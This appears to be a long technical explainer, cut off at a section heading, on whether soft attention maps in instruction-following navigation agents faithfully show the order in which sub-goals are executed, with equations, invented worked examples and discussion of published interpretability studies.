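# Attention weights as explanations: does soft attention over an instruction reveal the order in which an agent carries out its sub-goals?

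## Instruction-following agents and how soft attention works in them

An instruction-following agent is a program that carries out a command in ordinary language through a series of actions, in a simulator or on a robot. Many of these agents use an attention mechanism, which assigns a numerical weight to each part of the instruction every time the agent chooses an action. Researchers often plot these weights and read the plot as a record of which part of the instruction the agent was working on at each moment, but the plot can look convincing even if that reading is wrong.

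*Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Hong, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2020) splits a real instruction for a route through a house into four segments, each stating one sub-goal: enter through a glass door, go up some wooden stairs on the right, enter the doorway next to a bear head, and wait there. Suppose an agent does all four in that order, and its attention weight is largest on the stairs segment while it climbs and on the doorway segment once it reaches the top. An observer will probably conclude that the agent had finished with the stairs and gone on to the next sub-goal, and that the words about the bear head made it turn. The question is whether the weights support either conclusion.

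### The navigation task

Most research on this question uses vision-and-language navigation, a task that Anderson, Wu and colleagues defined in *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017). An agent starts somewhere in a building, receives a written route, and has to reach the end of it using camera images. The simulator holds 10,800 panoramic photographs from 90 real buildings, on average 2.25 metres apart, and the agent moves by jumping from one viewpoint to a neighbouring one. It ends the episode by choosing a stop action.

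Their dataset, Room-to-Room (R2R), contains 7,189 paths and 21,567 instructions, three for each path. The instructions average 29 words. A typical path is about 10 metres long and takes four to six moves. Hong and colleagues later divided the training and validation instructions into segments and asked paid annotators to mark the stretch of path for each segment. An instruction has an average of 3.6 segments of about seven words each.

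The usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent stops within three metres of the goal. People reached 86.4 per cent on the test buildings, and Anderson and colleagues' first neural agent reached 20.4 per cent. Scores have risen a lot since then. On R2R-CE, a version in which the agent moves continuously instead of jumping between viewpoints, *NaVIDA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.4 per cent in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 25 per cent for a 2020 baseline.

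Success rate is a poor guide to the order in which an agent did things. Anderson and colleagues deliberately left the path out of the score because many instructions do not specify one. Hong and colleagues describe an agent that failed to follow its instruction but still stopped close enough to the target by chance. Finding out what happened between the start and the end requires other evidence, and attention weights are easy to extract.

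### One step of an encoder-decoder agent

The first R2R agent had two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state. The encoder turns the instruction into vectors, and the decoder chooses the actions. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2019) kept this design in *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation*. A single step of their agent works as follows.

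Before the agent moves, the encoder produces a vector $x_l$ for each word $l$ of the instruction. At step $t$ the agent has a state $h_{t-1}$, a vector that summarises what it has seen and done so far. A learned matrix $W_x$ turns this state into a query, and the agent compares the query with every word by taking a dot product:

$$z_{t,l} = (W_x h_{t-1})^\top x_l$$

(Ma and colleagues first add a code for the word's position to $x_l$.) A higher score means a closer match. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, all of them positive, that sum to one:

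$$\alpha_{t,l} = \frac{\exp(z_{t,l})}{\sum_{m}\exp(z_{t,m})}$$

The agent uses the weights to average the word vectors into a single summary of the instruction for this step:

$$\hat{x}_t = \sum_{l} \alpha_{t,l}\, x_l$$

This is soft attention. The summary goes into the decoder, together with a similar average of the surrounding images and the previous action, and the decoder produces a new state $h_t$. Finally the agent scores each direction $k$ in which it could move. It compares the image features of that direction, $g(v_{t,k})$, with the new state and the summary taken together:

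$$o_{t,k} = (W_a\,(h_t; \hat{x}_t))^\top g(v_{t,k})$$

A second softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the possible moves. The instruction therefore affects the action directly through $\hat{x}_t$ and indirectly through $h_t$, which also depends on the summaries from earlier steps. The formulas do not require the largest weight to move forward through the text.

The following example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. To keep it short, each segment has one vector. *Towards Navigation by Reasoning over Spatial Configurations* (Zhang, Guo and Kordjamshidi, 2021) applies the same kind of attention to whole segments. With word-level attention, one can add up the weights of the words in each segment. Suppose that at the foot of the stairs the scores are 1 for the glass door, 3 for the stairs, 2 for the doorway and 0 for waiting. Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09, 7.39 and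 1, and the total is about 31.19. Dividing each exponential by the total gives weights of 0.09, 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03.

If each segment's vector has only two numbers, one for going through an opening and one for climbing, the glass door and the doorway are both (1, 0), the stairs are (0, 1), and waiting is (0, 0). The weighted sum is then (0.32, 0.64). If the agent used only this sum to choose between a staircase with features (0, 1) and an open door with features (1, 0), the scores would be 0.64 and 0.32, and the softmax would give the staircase a probability of 58 per cent. The two door segments still add to the open door's score. Hard attention uses only one segment, and if it selected the stairs, the staircase's probability would be 73 per cent.

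Repeating the calculation at other points on the route produces an attention map, a grid with the segments on one axis and the agent's steps on the other:

| Position of the agent | Scores | Glass door | Stairs | Doorway | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the glass door | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Foot of the stairs | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Top of the stairs | 0, 1, 3, 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
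| Through the doorway | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

The largest weights run along the diagonal. Ma and colleagues describe this pattern as ideal, with the agent attending to the beginning of the instruction at first and to the end as it nears the goal.

### Reading a transformer agent

Many recent agents are transformers, a type of network without recurrence introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Zhu and colleagues, for example, built their agent on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model for images and text. The agent receives the instruction, the current camera image and up to eight earlier images, and writes its next movements as text.

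The basic operation is the same as before. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with queries $Q$, keys $K$ (the vectors that the queries are compared with) and values $V$ (the vectors that go into the average), it is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. What changes is the number of times the model does this. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel with their own learned matrices, and the layers are stacked on top of each other. The original translation model had six decoder layers with eight heads each, so it computed 48 separate sets of weights over the source sentence for every word it produced. Vaswani and colleagues observed that individual heads clearly learned to perform different tasks.

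There is no single attention map in such a model, and the researcher has to decide which weights to plot. Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Verify then Steer*, give a recent procedure. They look at the pre-action position, the last position in the input before the model begins to write its action. From there they take the attention to the instruction at one fixed layer (for the agent of Zhu and colleagues, the layer they number −12) and average it over the heads. If $\alpha_t(S_j)$ is the resulting attention on segment $S_j$, and there are $K$ segments, the share of that segment is

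$$p_{t,j} = \frac{\alpha_t(S_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_t(S_i)}$$

They then condense the shares into a progress pointer, which is the average position in the instruction on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mu_t = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{t,j}\,\frac{j-1}{K-1}$$

For the invented map above, the pointer takes the values 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The pointer is convenient, but each step in computing it loses information. Averaging over heads can hide one head that behaves differently from the rest. The division leaves out all attention to the images, so the shares add up to one even if the instruction received only a small part of the total. A pointer of 0.5 may mean that attention is on the middle of the instruction or spread evenly over all of it.

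### Three claims about an attention map

People use attention maps to support at least three different claims. The text-order claim is that the largest weight moves from the first segment to the last as the episode goes on, which one can check by looking at the map. The execution-order claim is that, at each step, the largest weight is on the segment the agent is carrying out. Checking this requires a separate record of the agent's behaviour, matched to the segments. The causal claim is that the segment with the largest weight produced the action. Testing this requires an intervention, such as changing the segment and observing whether the action changes too.

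The order of the text and the order of execution can differ. Zhang and colleagues mention the instruction "Stop once you pass the counter on the right". Their software splits it into "stop" and "you pass the counter on the right", in that order, although the agent should pass the counter first. A perfectly diagonal attention map for this instruction would match the order of the text but not the order in which the agent should act. Such cases seem to be exceptions in R2R, where Hong and colleagues describe instructions and paths as running in the same order. For most R2R instructions, a diagonal map is therefore equally consistent with attention following the text and with attention following the order of execution.

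The causal claim can also hold or fail independently of the other two. An agent still on the stairs might put most of its attention weight on "wait there" and stop because of those words. Its attention would be ahead of its position on the route, but the attention map would correctly show the cause of the mistake, which would help anyone trying to fix the agent. The weights might instead match the agent's progress along the route while its action depends on something else, such as the images.

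Published work often moves from one claim to another without marking the change. Ma and colleagues interpret the weights causally, as indications of which parts of the instruction the agent uses to select actions, but then judge them by how close they come to a diagonal. Hou and colleagues also make a causal claim when they write that the distribution of attention reveals which segment the agent relies on for its next move, but the definition of the pointer does not establish this.

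### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect how the model actually arrived at its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

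A diagonal attention map is highly plausible because it resembles the way a person would follow directions, but that is no evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They object similarly to human-made labels, which reflect what a model should do. In navigation, annotated segments are therefore a sensible standard for the execution-order claim, which is about behaviour, but close agreement with them would not prove the causal claim. Jacovi and Goldberg regard heat maps, including attention maps, as claims about which parts of an input matter, and think these claims should be stress-tested. They expect no method to pass every test, so they recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

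Researchers still don't agree on how to measure this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that existing tests rely on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions across tasks and models.

### Origins in machine translation

The habit of reading attention as a match between input and output comes from machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector and handled long sentences poorly. To improve on these, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used a decoder that computed a new weighted average of the source words for each word of the translation. They called the weights a soft alignment and interpreted each one as the probability that a given output word translates a given source word.

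Their attention maps for English and French were largely diagonal, with exceptions where the two languages order words differently. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the attention jumped ahead to "Area" and then moved back one word at a time. The weights tracked a real difference in word order here, which made it attractive to read them as an alignment. But the researchers inspected only four sample sentences by eye, so their evidence mainly supports the plausibility of that reading.

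The idea soon spread to route instructions. In *Listen, Attend, and Walk*, Mei, Bansal and Walter (2015) treated direction following as translation from words into actions, and plotted which words their model aligned with which moves in a simple virtual world. They also trained a version that gave every word the same weight, which reached 68.05 per cent accuracy on single sentences, compared with 69.98 per cent for the full model. This suggests that the task could be done nearly as well with equal weights, but it does not show that the full model ignored its weights, because the two models were trained separately. Two years later, Anderson and colleagues took the attention function for the first R2R agent from another translation paper, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), which also included alignment maps.

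By then, translation researchers had started to question whether attention weights show word alignment. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared the weights with the output of a conventional word-alignment program and argued that attention does not play the same role as alignment, since its matches sometimes fit neither the program's output nor intuition. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) also found mismatches, and attributed them to attention on context words that influence the translation of the current word. If so, a large weight can fall on a word that helps the model translate a different word. Similarly, a navigating agent that is still carrying out one segment of its instruction might put weight on a later segment, such as one that mentions a landmark further along the route, because it helps the agent choose its next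 move.

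## Why attention weights need not show the order of execution

Attention and behaviour can differ when an agent reads ahead to a landmark, and also because of how attention weights are computed. These cases do not show that a particular agent's attention map misrepresents the order of execution, but they mean that the two are not guaranteed to match. Most of the theory comes from models of text and speech, so the navigation examples below use invented numbers.

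### Nothing in the softmax enforces an order

The softmax fixes the total weight at each step, but not how much of it a segment receives over the whole episode, or when. An agent with three segments to follow could produce this map:

| Step | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Every row is a valid set of weights, yet the largest weight never falls on the second segment and returns to the first at step 3. Raffel, Luong and colleagues (2017), in *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments*, point out that soft attention computes its weights without regard to the order of the input or to the weights at the previous step. Earlier steps still influence the weights indirectly, because the query comes from the agent's state. An agent can therefore go through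 the instruction in order, but it has to learn to do so from its training data.

Translation networks have shown both kinds of error. Older translation programs kept a record of the source words they had translated and finished only when it was complete, but networks with soft attention had no such record. Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, describe a Chinese sentence in which the network translated the word for "close" twice and left out the word for "be forced to". Adding a running record of the attention each source word had received improved both the translations and the word alignments.

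Speech synthesis is a useful comparison because the correct order is known, since the system has to speak the text from beginning to end. In *Probing Human Articulatory Constraints in End-to-End TTS*, Khadse and Kopparapu (2026) trained the speech model Tacotron 2 on normal recordings paired with reversed text. The model learned to match the first characters with the end of the audio, so the diagonal in its attention map ran the other way. Tacotron 2 uses a modified form of attention that favours steady progress through the text, but the direction of that progress evidently came from the data.

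Errors of order have persisted in speech synthesis. In *Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025), ordinary soft attention gave poor results, including some unintelligible speech, and the modified form still often repeated words. *RobustSpeechFlow* (2026) describes skipped and repeated text as still common, especially when the text is long or unlike the training data. But *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that two recent families of speech models, Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2, developed on their own attention heads that match text to audio, so orderly attention can emerge without a rule that requires it. Training on navigation probably encourages it less, because an R2R episode has only four to six moves from which to learn the match, while a spoken sentence has hundreds of short audio frames.

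### One vector can contain several segments

An encoder is designed to mix information from different words. In "walk to the couch and go around it", the vector for "it" is of little use without information about the couch. For the same reason, the vector at the end of a segment can contain information from earlier segments. Suppose the vector labelled "doorway" is 60 per cent doorway and 40 per cent stairs. An agent that puts all its weight on this vector still receives much information about the stairs, although the attention map suggests that it has moved on to the doorway.

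Tu and colleagues give this as a reason not to interpret a word's weight as the proportion of that word being translated. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the mixing in BERT, a 12-layer text encoder. They calculated how strongly a small change in each input token (a word or part of a word) would affect each vector in the later layers. After the first layer, the token at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent of the total effect. This fell to 14.4 per cent after the sixth layer and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, about 30 per cent of vectors depended more on some other token than on their own.

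Despite these figures, Brunner and colleagues could match 93 per cent of the last layer's vectors to the right input token with a simple learned transformation. They also found that most of the mixing was between nearby words. In a route instruction, the words in a segment would probably mix mainly with each other and with words in the segments next to it. This would still make the order harder to read, because neighbouring segments are the ones an observer most needs to tell apart.

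Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, estimated how much this matters in systems that transcribe or translate speech. They masked parts of the audio, recorded how much the probabilities of each output token changed, and compared these changes with the attention weights. The weights captured about 50 per cent of the relevance of the audio. The researchers then masked the encoder's output vectors instead, to remove the encoder's mixing from the comparison. The figure rose to between 52 and 75 per cent at best. Mixing therefore seems to explain some of the mismatch but leave a substantial part unexplained.

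### The agent can remember what it read earlier

A recurrent agent's state carries over information from earlier steps, so a segment of the instruction can affect an action several steps after its attention weight has dropped to almost zero.

A simplified agent makes this easy to see. Let its new state be half the old state plus half the current summary:

$$h_t = \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{x}_t$$

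The agent's state starts at zero. At step 1 the agent attends only to the stairs segment, and at step 2 only to the doorway segment. After step 2 its state is one quarter stairs and one half doorway, so a third of the instruction content in it comes from the stairs segment, whose attention weight is now zero.

A trained network does not have to forget at a fixed rate like this. It could read "turn left at the top" early on, keep it in memory while its attention moves to the next segment, and turn left when the top of the stairs comes into view. The attention map would then point to a later sub-goal than the one the agent was carrying out. In an extreme case, the agent could store the whole route at the first step and make little use of attention afterwards.

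Transformers can do something similar without a recurrent state. If the camera images come after the instruction in the input, the vectors at the image positions can take in information from the instruction in the early layers. A later layer that attends to an image would then receive some of that information, and an attention map that covers only the instruction tokens would not show this. The equations allow all of this, but finding out how often trained agents do it requires experiments that change the instruction or the memory during an episode.

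### A weight counts only together with its vector

A segment with a lower attention weight can contribute more to the weighted sum if its vector is longer. If two segments have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and vectors of lengths 1 and 5, the weighted vectors have lengths of 0.7 and 1.5, so the second segment contributes about twice as much. In the staircase example in the previous section, the vector for waiting was (0, 0), so the weight of 0.81 on "wait" at the end of the route added nothing to the sum.

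Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, built a method of analysis on this point. They wrote the output of an attention head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector for token $j$ after the head has applied its learned matrices. Instead of comparing the weights $\alpha_{i,j}$, they compared the lengths of the products, $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$.

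Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT put very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (the rank correlation was −0.69), so the token contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means that large weights on ordinary words did not systematically go with short vectors. But the lengths still varied, typically by about 22 per cent either side of a head's average, and common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones.

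The same researchers also extracted word alignments from a German-to-English translation model. At the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with the weights alone and 25.0 with the lengths of the products. A conventional alignment program, fast_align, scored 28.4. Some of the poor alignments that people had obtained from transformers therefore resulted from ignoring the vectors.

A segment's effect on the weighted sum depends on its vector's direction as well as its length, because vectors can cancel each other out. Suppose "turn left" has the vector (1, 0), "turn right" has (−1, 0) and "go up the stairs" has (0, 1), with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The weighted sum is (0, 0.2). The two turns cancel, leaving only the contribution from "go up the stairs", which has the smallest weight.

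Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction in their measure. They define the contribution of token $j$ to the output $o_i$ as

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the transformed vector and the cosine is 1 if it points the same way as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. The contributions always add up to one. In the example with the turns they are 0, 0 and 1.

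In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model, the attention weights alone explained 5.5 per cent of the variation in these contributions. Much of the discrepancy came from the first token, which often receives a lot of attention but contributes very little. Without that token, the weights explained 44.9 per cent, and weights multiplied by direction explained 83.4 per cent. If the first token of an agent's input belonged to the first segment, a progress pointer based on raw weights would shift towards the start of the instruction for reasons unrelated to the route.

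### Different weights can give the same output

Suppose three segments of an instruction have the vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the second is the mean of the other two. Attention weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give the weighted sum (1, 1), so everything the agent computes from that sum will be identical. Yet the second segment gets the least weight in one attention map and the most in the other.

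Brunner and colleagues proved that long inputs make this kind of ambiguity unavoidable. They call attention weights identifiable if the output of the attention head is enough to determine them. Let $A$ be the matrix of weights and $T$ the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors, so that the head's output is $AT$. Adding a change $\tilde A$ to the weights leaves the output as it was, and leaves a valid set of weights, if

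$$\tilde A T = 0, \qquad \tilde A \mathbf{1} = 0, \qquad A + \tilde A \ge 0$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The second condition keeps the sum of each row at one, and the third rules out negative weights.

Each row of $\tilde A$ has as many unknowns as there are tokens. The transformed vectors span at most $d_v$ dimensions, where $d_v$ is the size of the head, so the first two conditions impose at most $d_v + 1$ independent constraints on a row. If there are more tokens than that, infinitely many changes satisfy both conditions. The third condition is usually easy to meet, because softmax weights are positive and a small enough change will not make any of them negative. But if a head puts practically all its weight on one token, there may be no room for a change. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so the result applies to inputs of 66 tokens or more.

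This limits how far the theorem applies to navigation. An average R2R instruction has 29 words, so attention over the instruction alone will usually be below the threshold for heads of that size. Attention over three or four whole segments will be far below it. Ambiguity is still possible with segments, but only if their vectors happen to be related as they are in the example. However, a transformer agent that attends to the instruction and several images together can easily have an input long enough for the theorem to apply.

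Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object to the proof on the grounds that the alternative weights must be ones the head could have produced from its queries and keys, which are also limited in size. They trained a classifier on film reviews and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review in a sample of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. All the alternatives met the three conditions above, but the head could not have produced any of them. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the original proof suggests, though still not always unique.

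Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak on the separator token, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found with a different method. But effective attention can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights are positive and sum to one.

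### Heads and layers mix the input repeatedly

In a deep transformer, the attention weights at one layer apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Layers can also differ in which step they attend to. In the translation model that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, early decoder layers attended to the source word that matched the word the decoder had just received, while later layers attended to the source word for the translation it was about to produce. If navigating agents behave similarly, one layer might attend to the segment of the instruction that the agent has just finished while another attends to the segment it is about to start.

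The best-known attempt to combine the layers is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. It starts by averaging the heads in each layer $l$ to obtain a single attention matrix $A_l$. A transformer layer adds its result to the vector that was already there, so rollout gives half the weight to the old vector and half to attention. It then multiplies the layers together:

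$$R = \hat A_L \hat A_{L-1} \cdots \hat A_1, \qquad \hat A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for each position keeping its own vector.

Suppose a two-layer model has an input of two instruction segments followed by the pre-action position. In the first layer, the second segment puts 0.8 of its attention on the first segment and 0.2 on itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the pre-action position puts all its attention on the second segment, so a map of that layer would show only the second segment. Under rollout, the pre-action position gets 0.2 from the first segment, 0.3 from the second and 0.5 from itself, so the first segment accounts for 40 per cent of the instruction's contribution.

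Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token to see how much the prediction changed. At the last layer, rollout had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, against 0.29 for the raw weights. The advantage was much smaller in a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. There, the correlation with a different, gradient-based measure of importance was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the raw weights.

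Rollout assumes that information moves in proportion to the attention weights, that all heads in a layer count equally, and that each layer keeps half of the old vector. It also leaves out the length and direction of the vectors, and the feed-forward networks that transform each vector between attention steps. So it accounts for mixing across layers but still has the problems that arise within each layer.

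Work from 2025 and 2026 has identified another difficulty. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, treat rollout as a product of matrices whose rows each add up to one. Multiplying such matrices can make their rows more and more alike. They measure this with a coefficient equal to half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

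When $\kappa$ is small, every position has nearly the same profile of sources. In the transformers trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, $\kappa$ shrank with depth, though the theory does not guarantee this. If the same thing happened in an agent that processed a whole episode as one sequence, the rollout would be nearly the same for every step and would not show the order of execution, even if some individual layers did.

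In models that read from left to right, if all the rows become alike, they must all concentrate on the first token. This is because the first token can attend only to itself, so its row always has a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema similarly warn that rollout will favour early tokens in such models unless one corrects for it. The maps in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) also fit this pattern. Rollout in six language models was concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences.

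### When the weights would be a valid record

The weights would show what the agent used from the instruction at each step if all of the following were true:

- Each vector contains information from its own segment only.
- The action depends on the current weighted sum, and nothing from the instruction reaches it through memory or the images.
- The vectors have similar lengths and point in similar directions.
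- No other set of weights would give the same sum.
- The agent reads the instruction through a single head and layer, or the map combines several of them correctly.

Cunningham and Cirone point out that any analysis that uses weights alone implicitly assumes the requirement about lengths and directions is met. This requirement is difficult to meet in navigation, because segments that call for different moves presumably need different vectors. Researchers can avoid it by plotting contributions instead of weights. The requirements about mixing and memory are harder to satisfy, since encoders and recurrent states are meant to combine information. Bahdanau and colleagues also designed soft attention so that a model would not have to cut its input into explicit segments. Architectures that encode each segment separately and show the agent one at a time come closer to meeting these requirements,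 although the agent may still remember an earlier segment.

Even if all these conditions held, they would support only the causal claim. For attention weights to show the order of execution, the agent would also have to use each segment only while carrying it out.

The execution-order claim could also be true when none of the conditions hold. An attention head that had no effect on the agent's moves might still put its largest weight on the current segment at every step, because its query reflected where the agent was. Whether trained agents have such heads cannot be derived mathematically, but it can be tested by comparing their attention weights with an independent record of their behaviour.

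## Attention maps that seem to move through the instruction

Several research groups have plotted the attention of trained agents and seen it move through the instruction as the agent followed its route. The best-known map comes from Ma and colleagues, who recorded their agent's attention at every step of every run in the R2R validation sets, in both familiar and unfamiliar buildings, and averaged the results. The average lay close to the diagonal they regard as ideal. They suggest that the agent used its attention to complete the instruction in sequence.

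Ma and colleagues also plotted the attention of an earlier navigator as a baseline. Both agents began by attending to the first part of the instruction. The newer agent's attention then moved towards the end, while the baseline's no longer showed clearly which part it was using. A navigating agent therefore may or may not learn to attend to an instruction in order, and the difference between the two maps depends partly on how Ma and colleagues trained their agent.

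### Training attention to track progress

Ma and colleagues called their navigator a self-monitoring agent because it contains a progress monitor, a small component that estimates how much of the route is complete. The monitor receives the attention weights $\alpha_t$ directly. It also computes a vector $h^{pm}_t$ from the agent's memory and the current images, and combines the two:

$$p_t = \tanh\big(W_{pm}(\alpha_t; h^{pm}_t)\big) = \tanh\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{80} w_l\,\alpha_{t,l} + u^\top h^{pm}_t\Big)$$

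An instruction can have up to 80 words, and shorter ones are padded with zeros. The learned matrix $W_{pm}$ therefore consists of one coefficient $w_l$ for each word position and a vector $u$ for everything else. If the coefficients increase steadily from the first position to the last, the sum measures the average position of attention in the text, much like the progress pointer.

The estimate $p_t$ is trained to match a target based on the agent's distance from the goal. The target is 0 at the start, rises as the agent gets closer, and is 1 within three metres of the goal. It is negative if the agent is further away than when it started. An agent that began 10 metres from the goal and is now 6 metres away has a target of 0.4. The squared error of this estimate and the error in the agent's choice of moves have the same coefficient in the training objective.

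Because the estimate depends on the attention weights, changing the weights can reduce its error. If the coefficients increase along the text and the monitor estimates 0.2 when the target is 0.4, moving attention to later words raises the estimate toward the target. Ma and colleagues intended this effect and describe the monitor as a way to align attention with progress. Their diagonal is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn orderly attention when the training rewards it, but weak evidence about agents that learn only to choose the right moves.

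The monitor could estimate progress without a diagonal attention map. If its coefficients decreased along the text, attention that moved backwards would give equally good estimates. It could also rely on $h^{pm}_t$ and ignore the attention weights. Attention presumably moves forward because the agent learns to choose moves, and the first words of an instruction are usually the useful ones at the start of a route.

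Distance to the goal is also different from execution order. If the instruction is to walk around a table and then go to the door, an agent that heads straight for the door skips a sub-goal, but its progress target still rises. Some later agents were trained to estimate progress in more detail. For example, Pashevich, Schmid and Sun (2021), in *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained an agent for household tasks with separate penalties for errors in estimating its overall progress and its progress through sub-goals.

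### A comparison that changed two things

The self-monitoring agent differed from the baseline in a second way, which makes it hard to isolate the monitor's effect on the attention map. Its recurrent state carried information from both the words and the images it had attended to, a design Ma and colleagues call co-grounding. The baseline's state carried information only from images. They observed that the baseline's attention could therefore match what the agent had already seen instead of what it needed for its next move.

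In unfamiliar buildings, the baseline had a success rate of 27 per cent. Co-grounding alone raised this to 42 per cent, and adding the monitor raised it to 44 per cent. In familiar buildings, the figures were 54, 65 and 63 per cent. The monitor helped more when the agent used the monitor's estimates to choose between candidate routes, raising success in unfamiliar buildings from 49 to 57 per cent. The success rates suggest that co-grounding had a large effect on the agent, but they cannot show which change made the attention more orderly. An attention map for an agent with co-grounding and no monitor would have helped to separate the effects of the two changes.

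Co-grounding also limits what the map can explain. According to Ma and colleagues, the baseline chose its moves by comparing the images with only the words it attended to, while the self-monitoring agent also used its recurrent state, which could contain words from earlier steps. The self-monitoring agent's current attention weights therefore gave a less complete account of how the instruction influenced its moves, even though its map was neater.

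### What an average can hide

Averaging every run prevents researchers from choosing only the maps that look good, but it can hide what happened in individual runs. Suppose an agent makes two runs of four steps, each with a four-segment instruction. In the first run it attends to segments 1, 1, 3 and 4, so it never attends to segment 2. In the second it attends to segments 1, 2, 2 and 4, so it never attends to segment 3. The average of the two runs is:

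| Step | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This map is nearly diagonal and every segment receives some weight, although each run skipped a segment. With real instructions the gaps would be even easier to miss, because the segments begin at different words in different instructions. A later study found skipped segments in the self-monitoring agent's attention.

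A diagonal in the averaged attention map can also appear when attention does not respond to the agent's surroundings. R2R routes are short and mostly follow the order of the text, so an agent whose attention advanced by a fixed amount at each step would produce a good diagonal even if it walked the wrong way in many runs.

Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Chasing Ghosts*, built an agent whose attention depends on a step counter. The agent maps the building as it explores and uses the instruction to predict the path a human demonstrator would take across the map. For each step of the predicted path, a decoder produces one vector for the expected movement and another for the expected surroundings, each with its own attention over the instruction. The only new input to the decoder at each step is the step number.

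Anderson and colleagues plotted both kinds of attention for one instruction. The attention for movement focused more on words such as "left" and "right", and the attention for surroundings more on words such as "bedroom", "corridor" and "table". This split is sensible, and it lets the agent attend to two different parts of the instruction at the same step.

But the steps in these maps are steps of the predicted path, not the agent's actual moves. The agent recalculates all six steps from the beginning whenever it updates its map of the building. Since the attention depends only on the instruction and the step number, it would be the same if the agent had walked in the opposite direction. The component that chooses the agent's moves uses the predicted path, the distance to each viewpoint and whether the agent has already visited it, but doesn't receive the instruction directly.

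### Maps of single routes

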